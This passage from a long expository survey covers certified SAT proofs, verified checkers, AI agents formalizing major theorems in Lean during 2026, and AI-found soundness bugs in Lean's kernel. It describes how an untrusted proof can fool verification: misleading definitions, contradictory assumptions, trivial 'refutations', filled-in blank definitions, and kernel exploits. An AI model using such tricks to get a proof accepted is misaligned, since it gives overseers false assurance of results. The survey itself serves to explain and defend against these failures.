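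Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also wrote an unverified checker in C that used the same hints and ran about 100 times faster than the verified one. But both checkers need the hints to be added first, and when that time is included, the verified checker takes less than ten times as long as the C one.

Readers still have to trust Coq's translation of the checker into the programming language OCaml, the OCaml compiler and a small handwritten program that reads the files. Coq proves only that the theorem holds if all 1,000,001 formulas (one for each cube, plus one for their coverage) are unsatisfiable. The checking had to run on many processors at once, so unverified code outside Coq made sure that every formula was checked. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did not regard any of the gaps in the 2016 proof as a flaw, and their verification confirmed the result. But they had reason to replace DRAT-trim,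 which had accepted some invalid proofs.

### Larger results

Heule (2017) solved a similar problem in *Schur Number Five*, with an even larger proof. The problem is to find how many whole numbers, starting from 1, can be colored with a given number of colors so that no equation a + b = c has all its numbers in the same color. With two colors the answer is four. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Heule proved that with five colors the answer is 160.

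The solver took just over 14 CPU years to solve 10.3 million cubes, and the compressed LRAT proof takes up 2.18 petabytes. In the same format, it would be about ten times the size of the Pythagorean triples proof. It still appears to be the largest SAT proof on record. DRAT-trim took 20.5 CPU years to add the hints, and a checker verified in the proof assistant ACL2 took another 15.6 to check the proof. Together, these two steps took about two and a half times as much CPU time as the solving.

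Heule also guarded against the checker misreading its input. The checker wrote out each formula as it had parsed it, and a standard Unix program compared this copy with the original. Heule left only the encoding unverified, because a dozen lines of simple C code can produce it.

Other encodings are much harder to trust. The empty hexagon problem is to find how many points one must place on a plane, with no three in a line, to be sure that six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. By 2008 mathematicians knew that the answer was between 30 and 1,717. Heule and Manfred Scheucher then used a SAT solver for 17,300 CPU hours to prove that 30 points are enough.

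Because a formula with true-or-false variables cannot contain the points' coordinates, Heule and Scheucher used a variable for each set of three points, which records whether the path through them, taken in order, turns clockwise or counterclockwise. Thirty points have 4,060 such sets. These variables are enough to express whether a fourth point lies inside a triangle, which is true exactly when replacing any one corner with that point leaves the triangle's direction unchanged. Six points form an empty convex hexagon exactly when all 20 triangles they form are empty.

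Mathematicians in this area had usually taken for granted that the formula given to a solver was equivalent to the theorem it encoded. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) write that Heule and Scheucher had only sketched the argument for their encoding and had left several gaps. Subercaseaux and colleagues completed the argument in Lean, starting from Mathlib's ordinary definitions of points and convexity and ending with the clauses that go to the solver. No certificate for the formula can check this step. They then solved the formula again and confirmed the result with a verified checker.

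Justifying symmetry breaking can also take more CPU time than the search. Keller's conjecture is that if equal hypercubes fill a space, two of them must share an entire face. Dimension seven was the last open case until 2020, when Joshua Brakensiek and colleagues used a SAT solver to prove it by showing that a certain graph has no set of 128 points that are all connected to one another. Szeider later solved the formula again and turned its proof into a Lean theorem about the graph. Solving took 51 CPU hours and importing the proof into Lean took 199, including 180 for the steps that break the graph's symmetries.

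Szeider also imported the proof that 312 is a van der Waerden number, the smallest n for which every red-and-blue coloring of the numbers from 1 to n contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones.

| Result | Solving (CPU hours) | Proof size | Checking (CPU hours) | What the researchers kept or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 35,000 | almost 200 TB | 16,000 | 68 GB of cube files |
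| Schur number five, 2017 | 123,000 | 2,180 TB, compressed | 137,000, plus 180,000 to add hints | tools and proof parts |
| Keller graph, Szeider's run | 51 | 0.8 TB | 199 | 204 GB, compressed |
| Empty hexagon, Szeider's run | 17,300 in the original run | 174 TB | about a fifth of the solving time | no certificates |
| Van der Waerden number, Szeider's run | 4,045 | 26 TB | 1,087 | no certificates |

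The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the Pythagorean figure is for DRAT without hints and the others are for LRAT.

### Keeping or deleting the proof

Storage has become a bigger obstacle than checking. One response is to keep each file small. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025), which deals with two problems in Ramsey theory, repeatedly splits the difficult cases until every proof file is smaller than 7 gibibytes. The smaller files are easier to handle, but there are still tens of thousands of them.

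Another response is to delete each proof after checking it. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes a project that publishes only a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, for each deleted proof. Readers who rebuild a proof can use the hash to tell whether they have exactly the same file. But they cannot check a proof from its hash, and a different solver would produce a different file even if both proofs were valid. The computations took between 25 and about 1,300 core-hours each, including checking, so repeating them is practical.

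For the empty hexagon, Subercaseaux and colleagues sent each certificate straight from the solver to the checker and stored none. So anyone who doubts the result has to solve the whole problem again, which would take 17,300 CPU hours, or about a week on 100 cores.

Szeider ran into the disadvantages of this method in 2026 while solving the empty hexagon problem again. All 174 terabytes of certificates passed Lean's checker, but an early version of the import tool had used the same name for the incoming data in every run. The resulting axioms contradicted one another, so Szeider does not claim the combined theorem. The certificates no longer exist, so a corrected tool cannot reread them, and someone would have to solve all the cases again.

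Repeating a computation tends to take less computing time as the years pass. The original calculation of the van der Waerden number in the table took 13.6 CPU years in 2010, and Szeider's took less than half a CPU year. A new run with a different solver also gives more independent evidence than checking the same file again, but it helps only people with enough computing power.

Independent checks do find errors. In 2025 Rostami and Bright used a SAT solver to correct a published count of queen placements on a 16 × 16 chessboard from 43 to 371. Szeider confirmed the new number with a Lean theorem, but the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences still lists 43.

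The SAtRes group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology wants to make storing proofs practical. According to SAtRes' *DFG Project on Proofs as Big Data* (2025), checking a proof while the solver runs leaves no proof to share, while a single stored proof becomes too large to write and check in sequence. The group aims to use parallel proofs, such as those in its PalRUP format, while keeping the solver's slowdown to at most 10%.

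### What a verified checker guarantees

By 2017 researchers had used the proof assistants Coq, ACL2 and Isabelle to verify checkers. Peter Lammich's Isabelle checker used GRAT, a format that adds hints to DRAT much as LRAT does. Tan and colleagues later used the proof assistant HOL4 to verify the checker cake_lpr, which Subercaseaux and colleagues ran on the empty hexagon proof.

The central theorem about each of these programs is that the program is sound for every formula and certificate, including corrupted and malicious certificates. Szeider tested this by damaging certificates and intermediate files in 13 ways, such as cutting off the end or changing one digit, and Lean did not produce a theorem in any of these tests. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker will accept every valid certificate or that it will finish.

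The checkers' correctness proofs cover different levels of code. When the proof is about source code, as in the Coq verification of the Pythagorean triples, the compiler must be trusted. Lammich's newer checker, lrat_isa, is verified down to low-level LLVM code, which a compiler still has to translate for the processor. The proof for cake_lpr covers the machine code, because the CakeML compiler is also verified. Szeider compared these checkers on two certificates from Ramsey theory.

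| Checker | Level of the proof | CPU time for 276 MB | CPU time for 58.7 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | unverified | 2.8 seconds | 11 minutes |
| lrat_isa | LLVM code | 0.7 seconds | not tested |
| cake_lpr | machine code | 8.3 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Szeider's Lean tool | Lean source code | 13.1 seconds | 52 minutes |

The verified lrat_isa was faster than the unverified program, though it had the advantage of reading a more compact binary file. lrat_isa supports only additions that pass the RUP test, which Lammich notes has been enough for all the top solvers in recent SAT Competitions, with one exception in 2023. Verification had made the checker in the Coq project 100 times slower, but cake_lpr took only about four times as long as the unverified checker on the larger certificate. The solver had needed almost five hours.

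Checking also adds little delay if it happens while the solver is running. When Szeider connected the solver directly to Lean for the 58.7-gigabyte certificate, the whole process took 18% longer than solving alone. Memory use is also manageable. In a 491-gigabyte certificate, at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at once. Szeider reduced the memory needed for that certificate from 23 to 3.7 gigabytes by regularly clearing the entries for deleted clauses, though this took 45% more CPU time.

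Checking a certificate in Lean is slower than with lrat_isa, but it produces a theorem that other proofs can use. cake_lpr only outputs a message that the certificate is valid. Subercaseaux and colleagues had to add its result to Lean as an axiom, and readers must trust that the axiom describes the formula cake_lpr checked. Szeider's tool proves that link inside Lean, but it still relies on Lean's unverified compiler to run the checker, and each run adds an axiom that the theorem depends on. The van der Waerden theorem depends on 914,425 such axioms.

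When solvers on many processors exchange learned clauses, a checker may receive a clause from another machine without its derivation. In *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking*, Schreiber (2024) gives each solver its own checker, which attaches a cryptographic signature to every clause it confirms. The receiving checker accepts the clause if the signature is valid. In tests with up to 2,432 cores, the median slowdown was at most 42%, about a tenth of the overhead of earlier methods. However, Schreiber's checker is not itself verified, and the method leaves no proof once the run ends.

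### Knowledge without understanding

The Pythagorean triples proof also revived an old argument about what mathematicians want from a proof. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Heule recalls that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the 200-terabyte proof "the most disgusting proof ever". Heule replies that understanding is "highly overrated" in mathematics and that mathematicians undervalue trust. Heule argues that nobody understands all of mathematics, so everyone already builds on results that others have checked, and that a machine-checked proof is more trustworthy than most handwritten ones.

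This concern with trust came from working on solvers. In *Brute trust*, Heule describes a technique in one of Armin Biere's SAT solvers that deliberately removes solutions while keeping at least one. Biere had tested the code on a million small problems and considered it "experimentally correct", but he and Heule still worried about it.

Gowers, as Heule reports his remark, was objecting to the kind of proof and not claiming that the result is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, also separates these two issues. It contrasts the Pythagorean triples proof, almost all of which was generated by a computer, with an earlier kind of computer-assisted proof in which the machine only confirmed a lemma within a human argument. It still concludes that the formal verification leaves no question about the proof's correctness. This is slightly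 too strong, because the Coq version relies on some unverified components, but the remaining doubts concern ordinary software and have little to do with whether anyone can read the proof.

Heule's comparison with ordinary mathematics is less convincing as an argument about understanding. When mathematicians rely on a colleague's theorem, somebody has usually understood each part of its proof, but nobody has understood the million refutations. Heule and colleagues described such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. Heule also wrote in *Everything's Bigger in Texas* that a shorter proof would have been preferable.

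The computation did yield one partial explanation that a person can follow. If 2,520 is blue, 2,304 of the numbers up to 7,824 have the same color in every valid coloring. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always blue, while 625 and 7,800 are always red. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither blue nor red. Anyone can check this last step with a calculator, but the only known reason those four numbers have fixed colors is the computer's exhaustive search.

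Because the proof gives no explanation, it does not help with the next problem. Heule and colleagues conjecture that for any number of colors there is a point beyond which some triple must have a single color, but their result for two colors does not settle the case of three. They also raise the possibility that the conjecture is true but unprovable in the current foundations of mathematics, because each number of colors has only a proof by enormous case distinction and these proofs grow too fast as colors are added.

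## 2025 and 2026: AI systems that write Lean proofs

A SAT solver produces its certificate while it searches, but someone has to rewrite a mathematician's proof in a formal language before a machine can check it. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimate that this takes about a week per textbook page. AI systems began to do this work on a large scale in 2025 and 2026. Lean's list of milestones includes a Google DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AxiomProver, which solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of an AI-found counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, in a post copied on skybrian-links, describes this as a change in what seemed possible. Less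 than two months later, AI agents finished a much larger proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. He had needed a year to repair a gap that a reviewer found in an earlier version, according to Anthropic's announcement of the formal proof. The theorem was the last on Wiedijk's list of 100 challenges for proof assistants to be without a formal proof, according to Buzzard's blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026). Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem. The project is funded until 2029, and its goal for this period is only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

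On August 7, 2026, a small team at Anthropic set dozens of agents running its AI model Claude to work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People wrote a single line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and afterwards only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents finished on August 17. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the size of the proof as 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. That is about 100,000 lines of Lean for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's paper, partly because Wiles could cite decades of published theorems, while the agents had to prove most of what they needed. The code is also repetitive, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations from elsewhere in the project.

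The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation) with unusual properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve would correspond to a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that there would also be a modular form of a type that does not exist, so the equation has no solution.

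Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me. The Prove2Me platform, which solved this problem, divides a project into "cards", each with one theorem statement and links to the cards that its proof relies on. An agent facing a hard theorem can post the smaller statements it needs as new cards and prove the theorem assuming they hold. Other agents then work on the new cards, often in parallel. When an agent proves the last open card that a theorem depends on, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

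Before working on a card, other agents usually checked that its statement was true. Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement, but the agents could have spent days trying to prove it or built other proofs that relied on it. On the last morning, a lemma passed one review because the reviewer had argued a case in words. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent discovered that it had approved another false lemma. It had canceled multiplication by a number r from both sides of an equation between maps into an object whose points can be added. This isn't always valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so the doubling can't be canceled. The agent decided to post a correction promptly.

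### Rechecking the proof

Prove2Me's "proved" mark was not enough to establish the theorem, because the platform compiled each card separately and assumed that the cards it relied on were correct. Two cards that relied on each other could therefore both pass without either being true. When a member of the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent replied that this still depended on an independent recheck.

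The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the theorem had used "sorry" or any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones. They then ran comparator, an outside tool, which confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and rechecked the entire proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted the proof.

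The agents produced about six billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models write). Building the project takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gibibytes of memory. That is about 560 core-hours, compared with 16,000 for checking the Pythagorean triples proof. Smaller projects need far fewer resources. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

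The source code takes a lot of work to maintain. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. By Claude's own assessment, the code would also fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules.

The named theorems inside the proof are often weaker than the originals. For example, its "Ribet's theorem" covers only the case that the argument needs. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the code with the published papers, and found many differences in scope and wording but no mathematical error. These differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results. They do not weaken the main theorem, because its statement mentions only whole numbers, powers and addition. If the code had defined "modular form" in an unusual way and the proof still worked,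 Fermat's Last Theorem would still follow.

### How outsiders check an AI-written proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the reader. It tells users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is a precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

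The precaution is necessary because a Lean file is also a program that runs while Lean compiles it. It can delete files, change what a symbol means or switch off the kernel. The check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished theorem are therefore not enough to verify an untrusted file. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed these check marks beside a bogus short proof that relied on a bug Lean's developers have since fixed.

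A careful check of somebody else's proof has six steps:

1. Compile the code in a sandbox, which limits what it can do to the computer, and confirm that it produces no errors.
2. List the axioms that the theorem depends on. This also reveals any "sorry".
3. Export the finished proof to a data file, which cannot run any code.
4. Replay the proof through the kernel in a separate process.
5. Compare the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.
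6. Run a second, independently written checker on the exported file.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows why one step is not enough, using seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five others appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the last appears to prove that 1 is prime. The list of axioms exposes two of these six, and replaying the proof exposes a third, which had skipped the kernel. The remaining three use misleading definitions and pass every kernel check, including Nanoda's, so a person has to read the statement and its definitions to catch them.

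Comparator automates most of the procedure. Buzzard was still recommending an earlier tool, SafeVerify, on a forum for Lean users in November 2025, while Lean's developers were working on comparator. Comparator is now used to determine which solutions count on Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs.

The user gives comparator two files, as Lean's *Comparator* explains. The challenge file contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, and the solution file contains the same theorem with a proof. The program compiles and exports each file in a sandbox, then checks that every definition used in the statement, directly or through other definitions, is the same in both files. For example, the comparison fails if the solution file redefines a "prime" used in the statement. Finally, the program checks the axioms and replays the solution through the kernel.

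This guarantee assumes that the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, and that the sandbox works. It also assumes that the user has not already compiled the solution, because doing so could have altered the challenge file. The kernel must also be correct, but if the user also runs Nanoda, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this procedure came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. No readable paper existed to check it against. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

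The ordinary Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean assigns it a value anyway.

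Alpöge's code proves this statement and four others, including the generalized version. Sutherland (2026) published the results of these checks the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 175,187 files | No errors |
| List of axioms | Five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | 175,187 compiled files | Accepted |
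| Nanoda | Exported proof, 61.6 GB | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, another checker | Exported proof, 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of statements | Five main theorems | All match the trusted statements |
| lean4lean, another checker | 175,187 compiled files | Accepted, but five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |

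Comparator and the replay of the exported file through Lean's kernel were still running when Sutherland posted these results. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both checks had succeeded and that they had full confidence in the proof. Sutherland had run the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model wrote the proof. But dozens of people had compiled the code themselves and obtained an identical exported file, so the result does not depend on Sutherland's run.

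The exported proof is about a three-thousandth the size of the Pythagorean triples proof, and it compresses to 7.7 gigabytes. Anyone can download and check it without compiling the source, though the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in ordinary language. That draft had no checkable certificate, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

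### Results with and without Lean code

AI companies now often publish Lean code with new mathematical results. Willison (2026) reported on August 1, 2026, that OpenAI had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, and that none had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. All ten results came with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found no "sorry" in their main files, no added axioms, and no use of a command that hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler. The word "sorry" does appear in the release's challenge files for comparator, where it is expected.

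The same month, Anthropic announced that Claude had improved a classic result about the zeta function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. The employee who gave Claude the task was not a mathematician. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the paper, and its Lean version passed comparator.

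In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, and it published the complete argument in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorem as "forced blowup", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Alpöge on related problems. He announced three results hours before OpenAI and held back a fourth because its Lean verification was unfinished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean here as a time-stamp, which lets researchers claim a theorem before writing a readable explanation.

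A Lean proof of a theorem does not always show that the accompanying paper's proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof does not correspond to its written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if the code compiles and proves the right theorem, even if the system has replaced a faulty step with a different argument. The theorem is then correct, but the written proof may still contain the error.

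To translate a text faithfully, a machine must resolve its ambiguities. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is harder than every level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems, which includes the halting problem. The result applies to methods that must work for any mathematical text, so it does not prevent a specialist from comparing one particular theorem with its Lean version.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, all from the roughly 400 without Lean code. This is only weak evidence in favor of Lean, because few people can have read most of the papers closely in the first two months.

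A paper can also have Lean code without having a formal proof of its main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the main result. For example, one paper proves a conjecture about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers before some of the formal proofs were complete. By mid-November nobody had systematically run the recommended checks on the whole release, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

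The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The description fits most readers, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check, which is not true of an anonymous referee's judgment.

### Proving the wrong statement

In a 1997 essay, *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Robert Pollack imagined being handed a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked how it could justify believing the theorem. He divided the problem into two questions. The first is whether the file contains a proof of the formal statement, which can be checked with a simple independent program. The second is whether the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means, which a person has to judge by reading it.

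Even reading the statement on a screen can mislead. A Lean file can include a line that makes the numeral 5 stand for the number 4. Lean then accepts a valid proof of a theorem that it displays as "2 + 2 = 5". Wiedijk named this kind of fault Pollack-inconsistency. A system has the fault if it can prove a true theorem but print it in a form that the same system, without the extra line, would parse as a false statement. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants had the fault and proposed a small change to the code that prints theorems. Comparator catches this example because the 5 in a trusted challenge file has its usual meaning.

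A definition can also be wrong in a way that no printing code will reveal. A number is perfect if its divisors, not counting the number itself, add up to it. The divisors of 6 other than 6 are 1, 2 and 3, and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have long asked whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose an AI system has to prove that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect, but the formal definition adds up all the divisors, including the number itself:

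- Every number n greater than 1 has at least the divisors 1 and n.
- The sum of its divisors is therefore at least n + 1.
- The sum cannot equal n, so n is not "perfect".

This proves the formal theorem in three lines, and every kernel will rightly accept it. The mistake is easy to make, because Mathlib has one function for all the divisors of a number and another for only the smaller ones. If the challenge file contains the wrong definition, comparator will report that the statements match. A good way to catch such errors is to try to prove a few familiar facts from the definition. Here, an attempt to prove that 6 is perfect would fail, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12.

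Some mistakes make a statement false instead. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows a, b and c to be zero, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and can't be proved. When the task is to prove the statement, this kind of error is safer than one that makes a theorem too easy. But when the task is to prove or disprove a conjecture, an AI system can "refute" it with a trivial case like this one.

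Challenges that leave a definition blank create a similar loophole. For example, a solver might have to define a statement P and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer for P is "true" or "false". According to Lean's documentation, the solver can simply define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove. Comparator will accept this, so someone must always inspect the definitions a solver fills in.

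Errors of this kind have already led to mistaken announcements. In January 2026, before OpenAI's result, someone claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean. On the forum Buzzard had used, Tomas Skrivan examined the formal statement behind the claim, which came from a largely AI-written collection, and judged it wrong. One objection was that T, apparently the time for which a solution lasts, was a real number and therefore finite, whereas the prize problem asks about solutions that last forever. A month later, a forum user presented an AI solution to a problem labeled as open. Paul Lezeau explained that the label was wrong, because the formal statement was only an easy bound that mathematicians already knew.

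Jason Rute had warned forum users in December 2025 about a simpler trick, putting contradictory assumptions just before a theorem. Lean can prove anything from "let x be a whole number with x < x", for example. Rute thought such misleading proofs had been rare so far. Buzzard's figure of 13% covers code that leaves out a paper's main theorem, not proofs like these. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI systems formalize a statement incorrectly.

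The amount of reading needed to rule out such errors varies widely. The statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis each fit in a few lines on top of Mathlib, whose definitions specialists have examined carefully. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

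In that case, Buzzard considers a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the correct group would normally be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad, because an extra group on the list would leave the theorem true and make it slightly easier to prove.

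## 2026: AI systems find errors in the proof checkers

Until 2026, people found most soundness bugs by chance or by reading the checker's code closely. Researchers who were verifying Rocq's kernel estimated in 2020 that this happened about once a year. In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq. A dishonest author needs only one of these to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Over the next six months, AI systems found a series of similar errors in Lean, the language of the Fermat and Riemann proofs.

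### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A kernel must reject any definition that contains a free variable, which is a name that nothing in the definition introduces. Lean's kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for free variables, but not "opaque" definitions, whose contents later proofs cannot use. According to Lean's release notes (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program could already make Lean accept a bad proof by more direct means. The bug did not affect comparator.

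Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no "sorry" and no added axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda.

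On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traces the false result to two unrelated errors.

The error in Lean's kernel was a missing check on nested inductive types, which refer to themselves inside another type. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates, and checks the result. If the outer type had a parameter that its constructors never used, this replacement dropped the parameter, so the kernel never checked it. The fix makes the kernel check such parameters.

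Nanoda did check them, but when an expression extracted a field from a record, the older version did not confirm that the record had the type the expression named. Jeremy Chen had reported this error separately, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. The false disproof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the older nanoda inspected but accepted. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

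Lean's normal front end would have caught the bad expression. To get around it, an author needs metaprogramming, code in a Lean file that runs during compilation and can pass definitions directly to the kernel, so some users suggested restricting it. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can also write compiled files directly or alter memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own. Comparator did not protect against the bad definition, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026), because the definition survived export to a data file.

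Security specialists treated the bug like a flaw in any other important software. In a message to a security mailing list, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) warned that any Lean evidence used to certify aircraft software or smart cards would need rechecking with a repaired kernel. The message also quotes de Moura's prediction that "this is going to keep happening." A public vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, followed on August 20, with a severity score of 6.8 out of 10.

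### The August fixes

De Moura's prediction came true within weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026), released on August 10, sort the fixes by whether comparator users had been at risk. Some of the errors mattered only if a malicious program ran alongside the kernel. One of the new errors survived export. The kernel failed to recognize certain expressions that could stand for the type of all propositions. Nanoda caught all the mistakes in this batch.

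Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove a falsehood. Lean's developers fixed all three on August 21, along with a problem in an outside library.

| Fixed in 2026 | Error in Lean | Repair | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | No check for free variables in opaque definitions | Add the check | Comparator unaffected |
| July 28 | No check of unused parameters in nested inductive types | Add the check | Current nanoda unaffected; lean4lean had the same error |
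| August 10 | Failure to recognize some expressions for the type of propositions | Recognize them | Nanoda caught it |
| August 21 | A cache that made answers depend on the order of earlier questions | Use a simpler cache | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| August 21 | A test for propositions that answered "no" when it should have rejected the file | Reject the file | Nanoda had the same error; lean4lean probably did not |
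| August 21 | A memory counter that could overflow | Stop the counter at its limit | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime unaffected |
| August 21 | Arithmetic errors in old versions of the GMP library | Require a newer version | Kernels that do not use GMP catch them |

The cache stored the results of the kernel's equality test. This test never reports that two different things are equal, but it sometimes fails to detect that two things are equal. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The cache grouped things that had tested equal, so after the first two comparisons succeeded, the third would succeed too. The same comparison could therefore give different results at different times. A crafted file exploited this to make the kernel generate an induction principle whose parts did not match each other. The new cache stores only the exact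 pairs that the kernel has compared.

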